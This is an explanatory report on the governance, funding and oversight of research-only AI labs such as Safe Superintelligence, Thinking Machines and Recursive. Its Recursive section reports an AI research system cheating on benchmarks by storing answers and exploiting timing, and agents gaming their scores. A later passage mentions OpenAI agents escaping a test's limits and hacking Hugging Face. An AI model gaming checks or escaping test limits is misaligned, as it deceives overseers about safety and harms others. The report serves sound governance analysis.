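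Official filings add almost nothing. *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, an entry in Gleanmark's trademark database, lists three US applications from May 2025 and describes the owner as a corporation. Public benefit corporations are corporations too, so the entry doesn't settle whether SSI is one. Its legal form matters because SSI said in its founding statement that its "business model" insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI started as a charity and Anthropic created a trust, and outsiders could read at least some of the legal terms. SSI hasn't shown that anything insulates its safety work beyond the founders' intentions and the absence of a product.

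Sutskever's interviews are more informative. In November 2025 he spoke at length with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, mostly about why people learn so much better than models. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while a model needs enormous amounts of data and still makes mistakes that no comparable person would make. He attributes the difference to people being better at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

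Sutskever suspects that weak generalisation also makes AI hard to align. A model may learn human values imperfectly, and may then fail to act on them properly in situations its training didn't cover. If so, research on better generalisation would improve capabilities and safety together, which would give the phrase "in tandem" a concrete meaning. But Sutskever called it an open question how better generalisation would affect alignment. A system that generalises well might also pursue a bad goal more competently.

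Sutskever suggested that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* objects that people would then have no reason to expect to stay in control, or even to survive for long. Sutskever also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems but admitted that he didn't know how to impose one. He described no tests, thresholds or procedures at SSI.

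### What investors saw

Nvidia joined after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to the joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). The announcement describes SSI's aim as powerful and "robustly aligned" AI, but doesn't mention safety tests. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke only of the breakthroughs he hoped to see.

Nvidia's approval is weak evidence of safety. Its engineers could judge whether the research deserved a bigger computer, but that wouldn't show that the resulting model would be safe to run. Nvidia also makes the processors, and Globes expects SSI to pay the investment back by buying them. This would give Nvidia a reason to favour scaling even if the research were only moderately promising.

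The first investors can't have seen much, since SSI was less than three months old when it announced their $1 billion investment. They were probably relying on the founders' reputations and a private account of the plan. The public doesn't know what the later investors saw before they paid $2 billion. Sequoia Capital's web page about the company, *Safe Superintelligence*, has only one descriptive sentence, which repeats SSI's slogan about having one goal and one product. Investors may have contractual rights to much more information, but they have little reason to share it and would want to keep secret anything that raises the value of their shares.

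Nvidia's access weakens one possible excuse for SSI's silence, that its ideas are too valuable to publish. Sutskever told Patel much the same when he declined to explain his views on how people learn. But SSI was willing to show closely guarded research to Nvidia, which works with all its main competitors. It could presumably let METR or the UK AI Security Institute examine a model under similar confidentiality, without publishing anything about how the model works.

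### The case for working in isolation

The founders argue that a lab without a product can avoid competitive pressure and scale "in peace", as SSI puts it. Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. A lab that sells nothing can concentrate on research and enter the market only when it is ready, with no launch date to meet and no customers to lose if it spends another six months on safety.

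Anthropic's early history supports him, because the company withheld Claude only until competitors had narrowed the gap. A company with no interest in the chatbot market could have waited longer.

Sutskever said isolation also saves money. Companies with products use much of their computing power to answer customers' requests, and they need engineers and salespeople to support those products. Without these expenses, he said, the gap between their research budgets and SSI's is much smaller. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their computing power among many projects, and that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest possible computer.

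He may be right, but this is an argument that SSI can compete and has little to do with safety. It also fits poorly with the Nvidia deal eight months later, because once SSI had an idea it believed in, it wanted a much bigger computer, as its competitors do.

Without products, SSI avoids pressure from customers but still faces other kinds. Meta's offer led a co-founder to leave. Globes, citing unnamed sources, reports that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. SSI also competes for ideas, which pushes it towards secrecy because publishing its methods would give them to larger competitors.

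SSI may run out of money before it builds superintelligence. Sutskever expects it to take five to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. At the example lab's rate of spending, $8 billion would last a little over seven years, and SSI's costs will rise as it adds computing power. If progress is slow, it will need more investors or a product. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He said the plan might change because of long timelines and because of the value of having powerful AI out in the world.

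### The case for gradual release

Patel's main objection was that he couldn't think of another field in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Planes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are much harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason for superintelligence to be different. He added that a malevolent machine isn't the only danger, because nobody knows how people will use superintelligence or respond to it. Gradual access, he argued, would give them time to adapt.

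The comparison with aircraft is limited because investigators can study a crash and the industry can then change its designs, but if a superintelligent system escaped its developer's control, there might be no second chance. Patel's examples therefore support releasing weaker systems early, while failures are still survivable, but are much less reassuring about a straight-shot lab.

Sutskever accepted more of the objection than SSI's slogan suggests. He said that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the real question was what to release first. He compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn, and who could become a programmer or a doctor. He doesn't expect it to be able to do every job at the start, and he said deployment would include a period of trial and error.

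This is gradual in a different sense from a series of modest products. The number of jobs the system could do would grow slowly, but its ability to learn them would be superhuman from the first day. Safety testing is also harder, because the system would keep changing with experience after any test done before release.

Patel also pointed out that thousands of copies of the system could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The result might be superintelligent in practice even if the system never improved its own code. When Patel asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth and said that its speed was hard to know. He didn't explain how SSI would keep control of the combined system.

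Later in the interview, Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. He explained that people, including most of those who work on AI, can't really imagine very powerful AI. He thinks an essay about a future system is no substitute for seeing one, and told Patel, "You've got to be showing the thing." He expects people to change their behaviour as AI becomes more powerful, with governments taking a larger role and companies cooperating more on safety.

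*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* calls this defeatism. If people can respond to powerful AI only after seeing it, they will probably have already lost much of their ability to steer what happens. The commentary describes the approach as "the plan of not having a plan other than incrementalism". This is a good objection to relying on demonstrations in place of a method for keeping the system safe, but it seems too harsh as an objection to showing people the technology, since even a late warning can be useful.

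A year after the interview, SSI had shown the public nothing, so Sutskever's change of mind had not visibly changed the company. SSI could act on it without releasing a product, by letting independent testers look for faults in an unreleased model or by holding a public demonstration to show people what is coming. According to FutureSearch, Sutskever has not ruled out publishing research on superintelligence safety while keeping SSI's main work proprietary. Such papers might help other labs, but outsiders would still need test results to know whether SSI's own models were safe.

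## Thinking Machines Lab: founder control and the power of investors

Outsiders know little about who controls Safe Superintelligence. They know more about Thinking Machines Lab, because documents the company showed potential investors reached the press in 2025.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had unveiled the company that February. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) reports that she wanted to build systems that "work with people collaboratively" rather than only fully autonomous ones. By then she had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from competitors, according to Cliffipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*.

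In June the company raised close to $2 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. The investors valued it at $10 billion before their investment, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), and so at $12 billion after it. They seem to have known little about its plans. Future Nexus' *AI’s Pre-Product Gold Rush* (2025) cites reports that the pitch materials described neither a product nor a financial plan. According to GeekWire, one investor recalled "the most absurd pitch meeting", in which Murati couldn't answer questions about what she was building.

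### One vote more than everyone else

Stephanie Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas first reported the board rule in The Information in spring 2025, while the funding round was still under negotiation. The proposed terms would give Murati one more vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other four directors would have one each.

| Other four directors | Murati | Result |
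|---|---|---|
| All against | For | Passes, 5–4 |
| All in favour | Against | Fails, 4–5 |
| Two in favour, two against | For | Passes, 7–2 |
| Two in favour, two against | Against | Fails, 2–7 |
| Three in favour, one against | Abstains | Passes, 3–1 |

The other directors can decide something only when Murati chooses not to vote. Enlarging the board wouldn't help them, because each new director also adds a vote to her total. With *n* other directors, she has *n* + 1 votes out of 2*n* + 1, which is always a majority.

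Shareholders can normally replace a director they have lost confidence in, but the reported terms made this difficult too. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. If every other share had one vote, founders with 1 per cent of the shares would have 100 votes for every 99 held by everyone else. But they would need to vote together, and several have since left the company.

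Thinking Machines declined to comment on these terms, and the final version may differ. Outsiders could probably check by ordering a copy of the company's certificate of incorporation from the state. Most venture-backed American companies incorporate in Delaware, where anyone can order this document and a director can have extra votes only if it grants them.

Greg Sands, who has invested in start-ups for 25 years, told Garfinkle he had first seen such a rule only a few weeks earlier, in another deal. He thought it solved a real problem, because investors gain board seats with each funding round and can eventually outnumber the founders and independent directors. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures, another investment firm, objected that a board has no real function if one founder can win every vote.

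The rule could help or harm safety. Murati could cancel a dangerous training run, or spend an extra year testing a model, without persuading any investor. OpenAI's directors had no such protection from investors when they dismissed Sam Altman. But the rule also means that Thinking Machines' other directors could not stop a run Murati wanted, so the company's safety depends heavily on her judgement and on that of anyone who inherits her powers.

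*Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026, in her first major public appearance in 18 months, Murati argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks. If the reported rule is in force, her own board is a good example of that lack of checks.

### What the other directors owe

Even a director who is certain to lose every vote has a right under Delaware law to inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their position. An investor's representative on the board could therefore ask for a model's test results, put an objection in the minutes and resign if nothing changed. But the duty of confidentiality would usually prevent that director from warning the public.

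Directors must also act in good faith and with reasonable care, in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely overturn a business decision that directors made honestly and on adequate information, even if it turns out badly. They are stricter about boards that make no attempt to monitor serious risks. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. But the duty to monitor mainly concerns compliance with the law, and food safety law was already extensive. A court would have much less to enforce against a lab that falls outside most AI safety law.

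Thinking Machines appears to be a public benefit corporation, according to Cliffipedia. In Delaware, directors of such a company must consider the people its conduct materially affects as well as its shareholders. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce this duty. At a valuation of $12 billion, that stake would be worth about $240 million. An employee with a few shares could not sue alone, and neither could a safety charity. The legal form protects directors who put caution ahead of profit, but it does little to force others to do so.

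Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Its members could demand test results and question staff. At Thinking Machines, however, Murati could outvote them whenever a decision reached the full board, so the committee would need a veto.

### How an investor could intervene

Most start-ups give their investors much more control than Thinking Machines does. As Fan and Nguyen explain, venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with board seats and vetoes over certain decisions. Investors who control a board can dismiss the chief executive, and they can stop a training run by refusing to approve a budget. At Thinking Machines, investors could do neither without Murati's agreement.

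One funder did obtain a board seat for the sake of safety. In 2017 the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had no product at the time, so this is a close precedent for a research-only lab. But Open Philanthropy was donating to a charity and didn't need a financial return.

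Larger investors also tend to negotiate information rights, which give them regular accounts, an annual budget and some access to managers. Investors can't use these rights to stop a training run, and they may not notice one from the accounts. The example lab's $280 million run would stand out, but Inkling, the first model Thinking Machines trained from scratch, would have been easier to miss.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the figures needed for a rough estimate. The model uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 45 trillion tokens, small pieces of text, images, audio and video. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

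- 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1×10^25 operations
- 1.1×10^25 operations ÷ 4×10^14 per chip per second ≈ 7.7 million chip-hours
- 7.7 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $15 million

By this estimate, the main training run would have used less than 1 per cent of the $2 billion round. That excludes later stages of training, failed runs and salaries. An investor who wanted to know whether the model was dangerous would need a contractual right to its test results.

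Protective provisions are more promising. They require investors' consent for listed decisions, typically a sale of the company, changes to its charter or new shares that rank ahead of existing ones. Investors exercise this veto as shareholders, so Murati's board vote wouldn't override it. A contract could also require their consent for a safety-related decision, such as training a model with more than 10^26 operations before outside experts have tested its predecessor. Investors could ask a court to enforce that requirement before training began.

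Anthropic's early investors accepted a related arrangement in 2021, when their funding documents included the predecessor of the company's trust. But the founders had proposed it, and it gave investors no veto over training. An investor who insisted on such a veto today might lose the deal to one who didn't.

Voluntary codes are much weaker. In November 2023 the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published AI commitments for start-ups and their investors, and more than 30 venture firms signed, including General Catalyst. The commitments cover transparency, forecasting risks and testing products for safety. They give investors no right to stop anything, and product testing is of limited use at a company without a product.

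An investor with no veto can still refuse to contribute to the next funding round. Garfinkle reports that founders have to keep earning unusual board powers, because later investors can demand ordinary terms if the company performs poorly. Fan and Nguyen write that new investors may even install a new board when a company has to sell shares at a lower price than before. But this threat takes effect slowly, since the example lab could complete its training run in a little over three months and not need more money for another two years.

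Refusing to invest over safety also works only if other investors refuse too. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* named Accel, an existing investor, as the likely leader of the round, which the company was still preparing in November. With demand this strong, a single investor who refused to invest over safety would probably not change much.

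Investors' best-known intervention at an AI lab was in November 2023, when they pressed OpenAI to bring Sam Altman back. Contracts and board minutes are mostly private, so some investors may have used their rights to promote safety without the public knowing.

### Why the money comes all at once

Biotech companies also spend years on research before they can sell anything. According to GeekWire, a new drug takes about a decade and $1 billion to develop, and fewer than one in ten drugs that have not yet reached human trials will ever go on sale. Biotech investors therefore pay in instalments as results arrive, whereas the new AI labs get most of their money at once, largely because of their founders' careers.

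If the example lab's $3 billion came in three equal instalments, the first would last about 11 months and the second would run out before the end of the second year. Before making each of the two later payments, investors could ask how the lab stored its weights, what its model could do and who had tested it. If the lab received all the money at once, the founders would not have to answer these questions for two years and nine months.

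The biotech model might not transfer to AI labs. Drug companies need a regulator's permission before they test a new drug on people, and their trials use widely accepted measures of harm. AI researchers have no equivalent test to show that a model is safe. Investors would probably tie payments to capabilities, which are easier to measure, and this could encourage a lab to rush. Labs also need to commit to large amounts of computing power well in advance, which is hard if half the money might never arrive.

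Investors could avoid some of these problems by requiring an outside evaluation before each payment and paying regardless of the result. They would at least learn what they were funding. Coordination would be difficult because each of these rounds had ten to twenty investors, according to GeekWire, and each could leave the work to someone else.

The usual terms also limit what investors can lose. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle that a company like Microsoft might pay $1 billion or $2 billion just to hire Murati's team. Preferred shareholders normally have a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything. If they paid $2 billion for a sixth of a company that then sold for $2 billion, they would recover all their money, rather than the $333 million that a sixth of the price would give them. If the company succeeded, they might own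 part of the next Google, but they would generally lose no more than their investment even if its model harmed the public.

### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Nvidia owns shares in nine of Etzioni's twelve labs and makes the chips that most of them need. In March 2026 it made a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, which agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems starting in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Under the assumptions used for Safe Superintelligence, a gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100 chips, which could repeat the example lab's training run in about eight days. The newer systems would be faster. In the talks reported in September, Nvidia would have supplied about half of the new money.

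Nvidia probably knows more than any other company about the labs' plans for computing power, because it sees orders and delivery dates long before a training run starts. It is also helping Thinking Machines design systems for training and running models, which should give Nvidia's engineers a good idea of what the lab can train. The engineers might not know how a finished model behaves unless the lab showed them, as Safe Superintelligence showed Nvidia some of its research.

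Nvidia could delay a training run by withholding chips, but only before delivery. After that, the lab can use them as it likes, and a lab that Nvidia refused could try to rent chips from a cloud company. Nvidia would have more influence if it set the same condition for every large customer, such as outside testing of any model trained on a gigawatt of its systems. This would affect many labs at once without putting any of them at a disadvantage. The announcement of the Thinking Machines deal contains no such condition.

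Nvidia's financial interest helps explain why. Jensen Huang told analysts in August 2025 that Nvidia's products account for roughly $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. That is more than ten times the $2.5 billion to $3 billion that Nvidia might invest in the new round. Even if its shares in the labs lost most of their value, Nvidia might still profit from the deals, provided the labs kept buying chips. A lab that paused training for six months to study a worrying result might postpone its next order.

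In one respect, Nvidia has more reason to be careful than an ordinary investor. A disaster at one lab could damage Nvidia's eight other investments and lead governments to restrict large training runs, which would hurt chip sales. But refusing a customer would cost Nvidia revenue immediately, while the benefits would be uncertain and go largely to others.

### From no product to open weights

Thinking Machines announced Tinker on 1 October 2025. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*, users fine-tune (further train) existing models by sending training jobs over the internet, which the company runs on its own computers. Etzioni still called Tinker a limited research release in May 2026, but the company had announced its general availability before the Nvidia deal in March. By a strict definition, Thinking Machines had therefore stopped being a research-only lab before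 he published his table.

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling and published the weights, so anyone could download and modify the model. In a demonstration, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself into a version that never used the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker and evaluated the result. The exercise was harmless, but it involved the same basic steps as using a model to improve its successor.

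The company had published very little about safety when it raised its $2 billion, but it later reported more about Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The company's staff also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because anyone with the weights could do the same. They found no significant new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) places the model well below the most capable public systems on loss of control.

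This is far more than Safe Superintelligence has published, and investors' powers don't seem to explain the difference. Thinking Machines had something to release and wanted developers to trust it. The tests have an important limit, because the company asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Each new open-weight model from a competitor therefore makes the standard easier to meet. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

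Thinking Machines Lab plans to publish a more detailed framework with "stop conditions", but these would limit only how widely it makes a model available, not training or internal use. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes how the company followed its staged approach with its next model. On 5 November it offered the model through Tinker but held back the weights until outside testers had finished. The company could still withdraw access, but customers were already using the model before its safety tests were complete. Other people had used even earlier versions through OpenCode, a coding tool, where the model was called Fledge-Alpha.

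### Staff who leave

Meta tried to hire several of Murati's staff in 2025 with packages worth more than $1 billion, according to Future Nexus. The attempts failed at first, but co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that autumn.

A larger break came on 14 January 2026, when Murati told a staff meeting that she had dismissed Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer and another co-founder, for poor performance and for talking to competitors. Luke Metz, also a co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher, resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended, which reportedly surprised Murati. The Decoder gives this account, citing The Information. OpenAI soon announced that it was rehiring all three, Fortune (2026) reported. Murati made Soumith Chintala chief technology officer, according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI*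 (2026).

Less than a year after the launch, three of the six co-founders had left. Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the departures continued, and that by November a third of the team had left, some for Meta.

The January departures show how much damage resignations can do, but not how staff would react to a dangerous model, because none of the reported reasons for leaving involved safety. The Decoder said the departures might jeopardise a planned funding round at a valuation of $50 billion, and eight months later the company was negotiating at about $40 billion. That was still four times the valuation before its first round, and Murati remained in charge. OpenAI's employees had far more influence over Altman's dismissal because they acted together.

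People who leave one at a time are easier to replace than a group that leaves together. They also take their knowledge of any problem with them, often to a competitor with its own secrets to protect. A chief technology officer is well placed to notice a dangerous model and object to its use, but an executive dismissed by Murati at Thinking Machines could not expect the board to overrule her.

If a third of the example lab's staff (27 people) left, outsiders would probably notice. But they couldn't tell whether the reason was safety, pay or a quarrel with the founder unless someone explained, which is why legal protection for whistleblowers matters.

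## Ineffable, AMI Labs and Recursive Superintelligence: research on new kinds of AI

Thinking Machines' Inkling works much like other language models, so outside testers could examine it with familiar methods. Three more of Etzioni's twelve labs, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Recursive Superintelligence, want to build something different. Together they have raised about $2.8 billion. According to GeekWire, all twelve labs argue that scaling up today's language models won't be enough. If they are right, the next dangerous system may not fit the definitions that lawmakers wrote with language models in mind.

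### Ineffable: learning by trial and error

David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind before he started Ineffable in London. In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers of language models also use this method, but mostly after the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Silver wants his "superlearner" to learn without that writing, by acting inside simulated worlds, because he thinks language models only recombine what people have already written (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*).

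The best evidence for this approach comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Huang and Lin wrote *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* for Sequoia Capital, which co-led Ineffable's first funding round. They credit the removal of human data with raising the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points below an opponent would expect to win about one game in 1,800.

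That comparison overstates the benefit of leaving out human data, because DeepMind had also redesigned the program. A version called AlphaGo Master, which combined most of the new design with human games, reached a rating of about 4,860, and AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Leaving out human data therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. Nobody has a perfect simulation of chemistry, let alone of society, and a program that maximises its reward will exploit any errors in the simulation. The claim that the method can extend from games to all knowledge is still conjecture.

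Silver discussed safety in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 paper with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose ideas Huang and Lin call Ineffable's "north star". Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn to notice when people are unhappy with its behaviour, and that developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. They also expect the time needed for real-world trials to slow self-improvement. But they concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene and that such agents may be harder to interpret. The argument about time is weak for a system that learns in simulation, where a computer can run through years of experience in hours.

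Ineffable's investors have said little about its precautions. Index Ventures writes in *The Superlearner* that it "pushed hard on governance" and liked Silver's answers, but it doesn't say what they were. Huang and Lin don't mention safety.

Outsiders can still learn more about who controls Ineffable than about who controls Safe Superintelligence, because Britain's company register, Companies House, is public. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, used it to trace changes in Ineffable's control. The entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January. A month later Rose was no longer a "person with significant control", normally someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, and he left the board in July. The register also publishes annual accounts, but none of these documents would describe a model. A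 new private company normally has 21 months to file its first accounts, which gives Ineffable until August 2027.

### The British government as a shareholder

Two public bodies own shares in Ineffable. The British Business Bank, a government-owned development bank, invested $20 million. The Sovereign AI Fund, which has £500 million for British AI companies, also invested but did not disclose the amount. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* puts a typical investment by the fund at £1 million to £10 million. If the fund invested £10 million and both bodies bought at the $5.1 billion valuation, the government owns roughly 0.65 per cent of the company.

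A stake of that size gives the government almost no power under ordinary company law. Shareholders need 5 per cent of the votes to call a general meeting and more than 25 per cent to block a change to the company's constitution. The investment contract could give officials more rights, such as access to test results, but its terms are private.

The public record contains no sign of a safety condition on the fund's investments. The fund invests alongside others on commercial terms, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) lists the goals by which officials will judge the fund, including growing important AI companies, keeping them in Britain and attracting private capital. An independent committee makes most of the investment decisions. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked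 questions* covers relocation abroad, due diligence and copyright, but has no question about whether the AI is safe.

In another answer, Narayan said that companies must pass due diligence and comply with all applicable laws. Complying with the law does little for safety while Britain relies mostly on voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies. In September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether those commitments were still sufficient, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Politicians have pressed hardest on copyright law, which hardly affects a lab that wants to use no human data.

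The government might get more influence from the computers it lends than from its shares. Sovereign AI (2026) offers Ineffable access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers, and it could make that access conditional on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. There is a precedent for such a condition. According to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that companies must respect copyright while using publicly funded computing time.

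Even so, Ineffable could manage without the state's computers. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At the speed assumed for the example lab, a training run of 10^26 operations would take almost 18 months on all of them, so a lab with $1.1 billion would probably rent a larger cluster elsewhere.

Ministers have a stronger power over the company's ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block a buyer from taking more than a quarter of an AI company. They could use this power to prevent a foreign takeover, but not to stop a training run.

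The investment also gives the government conflicting aims. Its financial stake is tiny, but ministers have called the fund a "bet on Britain" and want its companies to stay. An official who proposed strict rules for Ineffable would have to answer the objection that Silver could move abroad. The British Business Bank says its investment implies no government endorsement of the company or its products. This disclaimer is sensible because customers and other investors could easily mistake public money for a safety check.

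### AMI Labs: predicting how the world changes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chairs AMI Labs, and Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive, according to *AMI Labs*, a profile by the venture firm Serena. The lab builds world models, which predict how a situation will develop and how an action would change it.

LeCun's preferred design has two main parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns a frame of video into a list of numbers that describes what matters, such as the position of a cup, and omits unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves. The predictor takes this list and a possible action, and estimates what the list will be a moment later. In training, the system compares this estimate with the encoder's list for the real next frame. The data need no human labels, so researchers call the method self-supervised learning.

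Such a system can then plan. If *s* is the current state, *a* an action and *f* the predictor, planning works like this:

- The predictor estimates each next state as *f*(*s*, *a*), and repeats this for a whole sequence of actions.
- The planner scores how well the final state meets the goal.
- It discards every sequence in which a predicted state breaks a guardrail, such as "the robot arm stays 30 centimetres away from people".
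- It carries out the best sequence left.

Conffab's *AMI Labs* quotes the company's statement that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails". In AMI's design, these are explicit rules that engineers can inspect. That is an advantage over training a language model to refuse harmful requests, because developers can't be certain that the training will hold. But the rules protect people only if the system predicts the results of its plans accurately and the rules cover every serious harm. Planners also tend to select plans whose results are overestimated, because the error can give those plans the best scores. AMI's statement doesn't specify the guardrails or who will set them.

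AMI is more open about its science than the other labs. Metavert's *AMI Labs* reports that the company has promised to publish papers and release code, and quotes LeBrun as saying that "things move faster when they're open". Outside researchers could therefore find weaknesses in the method early, but they would still need access to a particular model to know how it behaves in a factory or a hospital.

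### Recursive Superintelligence: AI that improves AI

Recursive is working on the feedback loop that worries Stix and colleagues most. Its system proposes an idea for improving AI, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Richard Socher, the chief executive, says in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026) that "AI is code, and AI can code." The announcement names investors, including GV and Nvidia, but no directors or outside overseers.

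The first results are real but narrow. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that its system found a way to train a small language model to the same quality about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best method. In a race to train another small model, the system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The third task was to speed up code that runs on AI chips. Recursive chose these tasks partly because a computer can score them reliably.

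The system also cheated. Some of its submissions stored answers for reuse or exploited the way the benchmark measured time, and it made such attempts in all three contests, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. Recursive responded with stricter automatic checks. Anthropic saw similar behavior when it asked nine AI agents to work on a problem in alignment research, how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. On a scale where 1 is perfect success, two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also gamed their scores in ways Anthropic had not anticipated.

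These experiments show that AI can do useful AI research when a program can grade the answer. They don't show that the loop will continue to superintelligence, since much research can't be graded automatically. They also make the safety problem concrete. Cheating on a speed test wastes some computing time, but a system that cheats on a safety test could mislead its developers about how safe its successor is.

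Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, defends the project in his essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and that someone will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be involved. He also thinks the same methods can make AI safer. One of his examples is Rainbow Teaming, which automatically evolves many kinds of prompts that make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the faults.

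The last argument is the strongest, because automated testing could keep pace with automated research better than people can. The argument from inevitability is weaker, because even if someone will eventually build such a system, another well-funded lab could bring the date forward and leave less time for safety research.

Clune promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and "scale those efforts as needed", but names no capability that would make the company stop. He has supported more specific commitments before. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 Science article that he co-wrote and cites in the essay, asked major AI companies to say in advance what they would do if a model crossed particular red lines, and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A third of the $650 million Recursive has raised is about $217 million.

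Outside organisations are only beginning to work on governing self-improving AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a programme that started in August with a grant of $875,000, less than 1/700 of Recursive's funding.

### Do the legal definitions fit?

California's SB 53 covers only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act also mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, but introduces it with the word "including", so it is an example and not a requirement.

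| Test | Superlearner trained only in simulation | World model trained on video | The example lab's language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: broad data set | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53: designed for general output | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| SB 53: adaptable to many tasks | If it works as intended | Probably | Yes |
| EU: displays significant generality | If it works as intended | Depends on the model | Yes |

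The superlearner may not meet the first condition. A company could argue that it used no data set because the system created its own experience. A regulator could answer that stored experience is data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from 4.9 million recorded games against itself. Those games were not a broad data set, but a simulation rich enough to teach physics and language would produce very varied records. The regulator has the better argument, because SB 53 counts "evading the control" of a developer as a catastrophic risk, and that risk does not depend on how the model learned. But no court has decided the question.

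If the example lab had run all 2×10^26 of its operations in simulation, its money, staff and security risks would be the same, but its status as a frontier developer would depend on the meaning of "data set".

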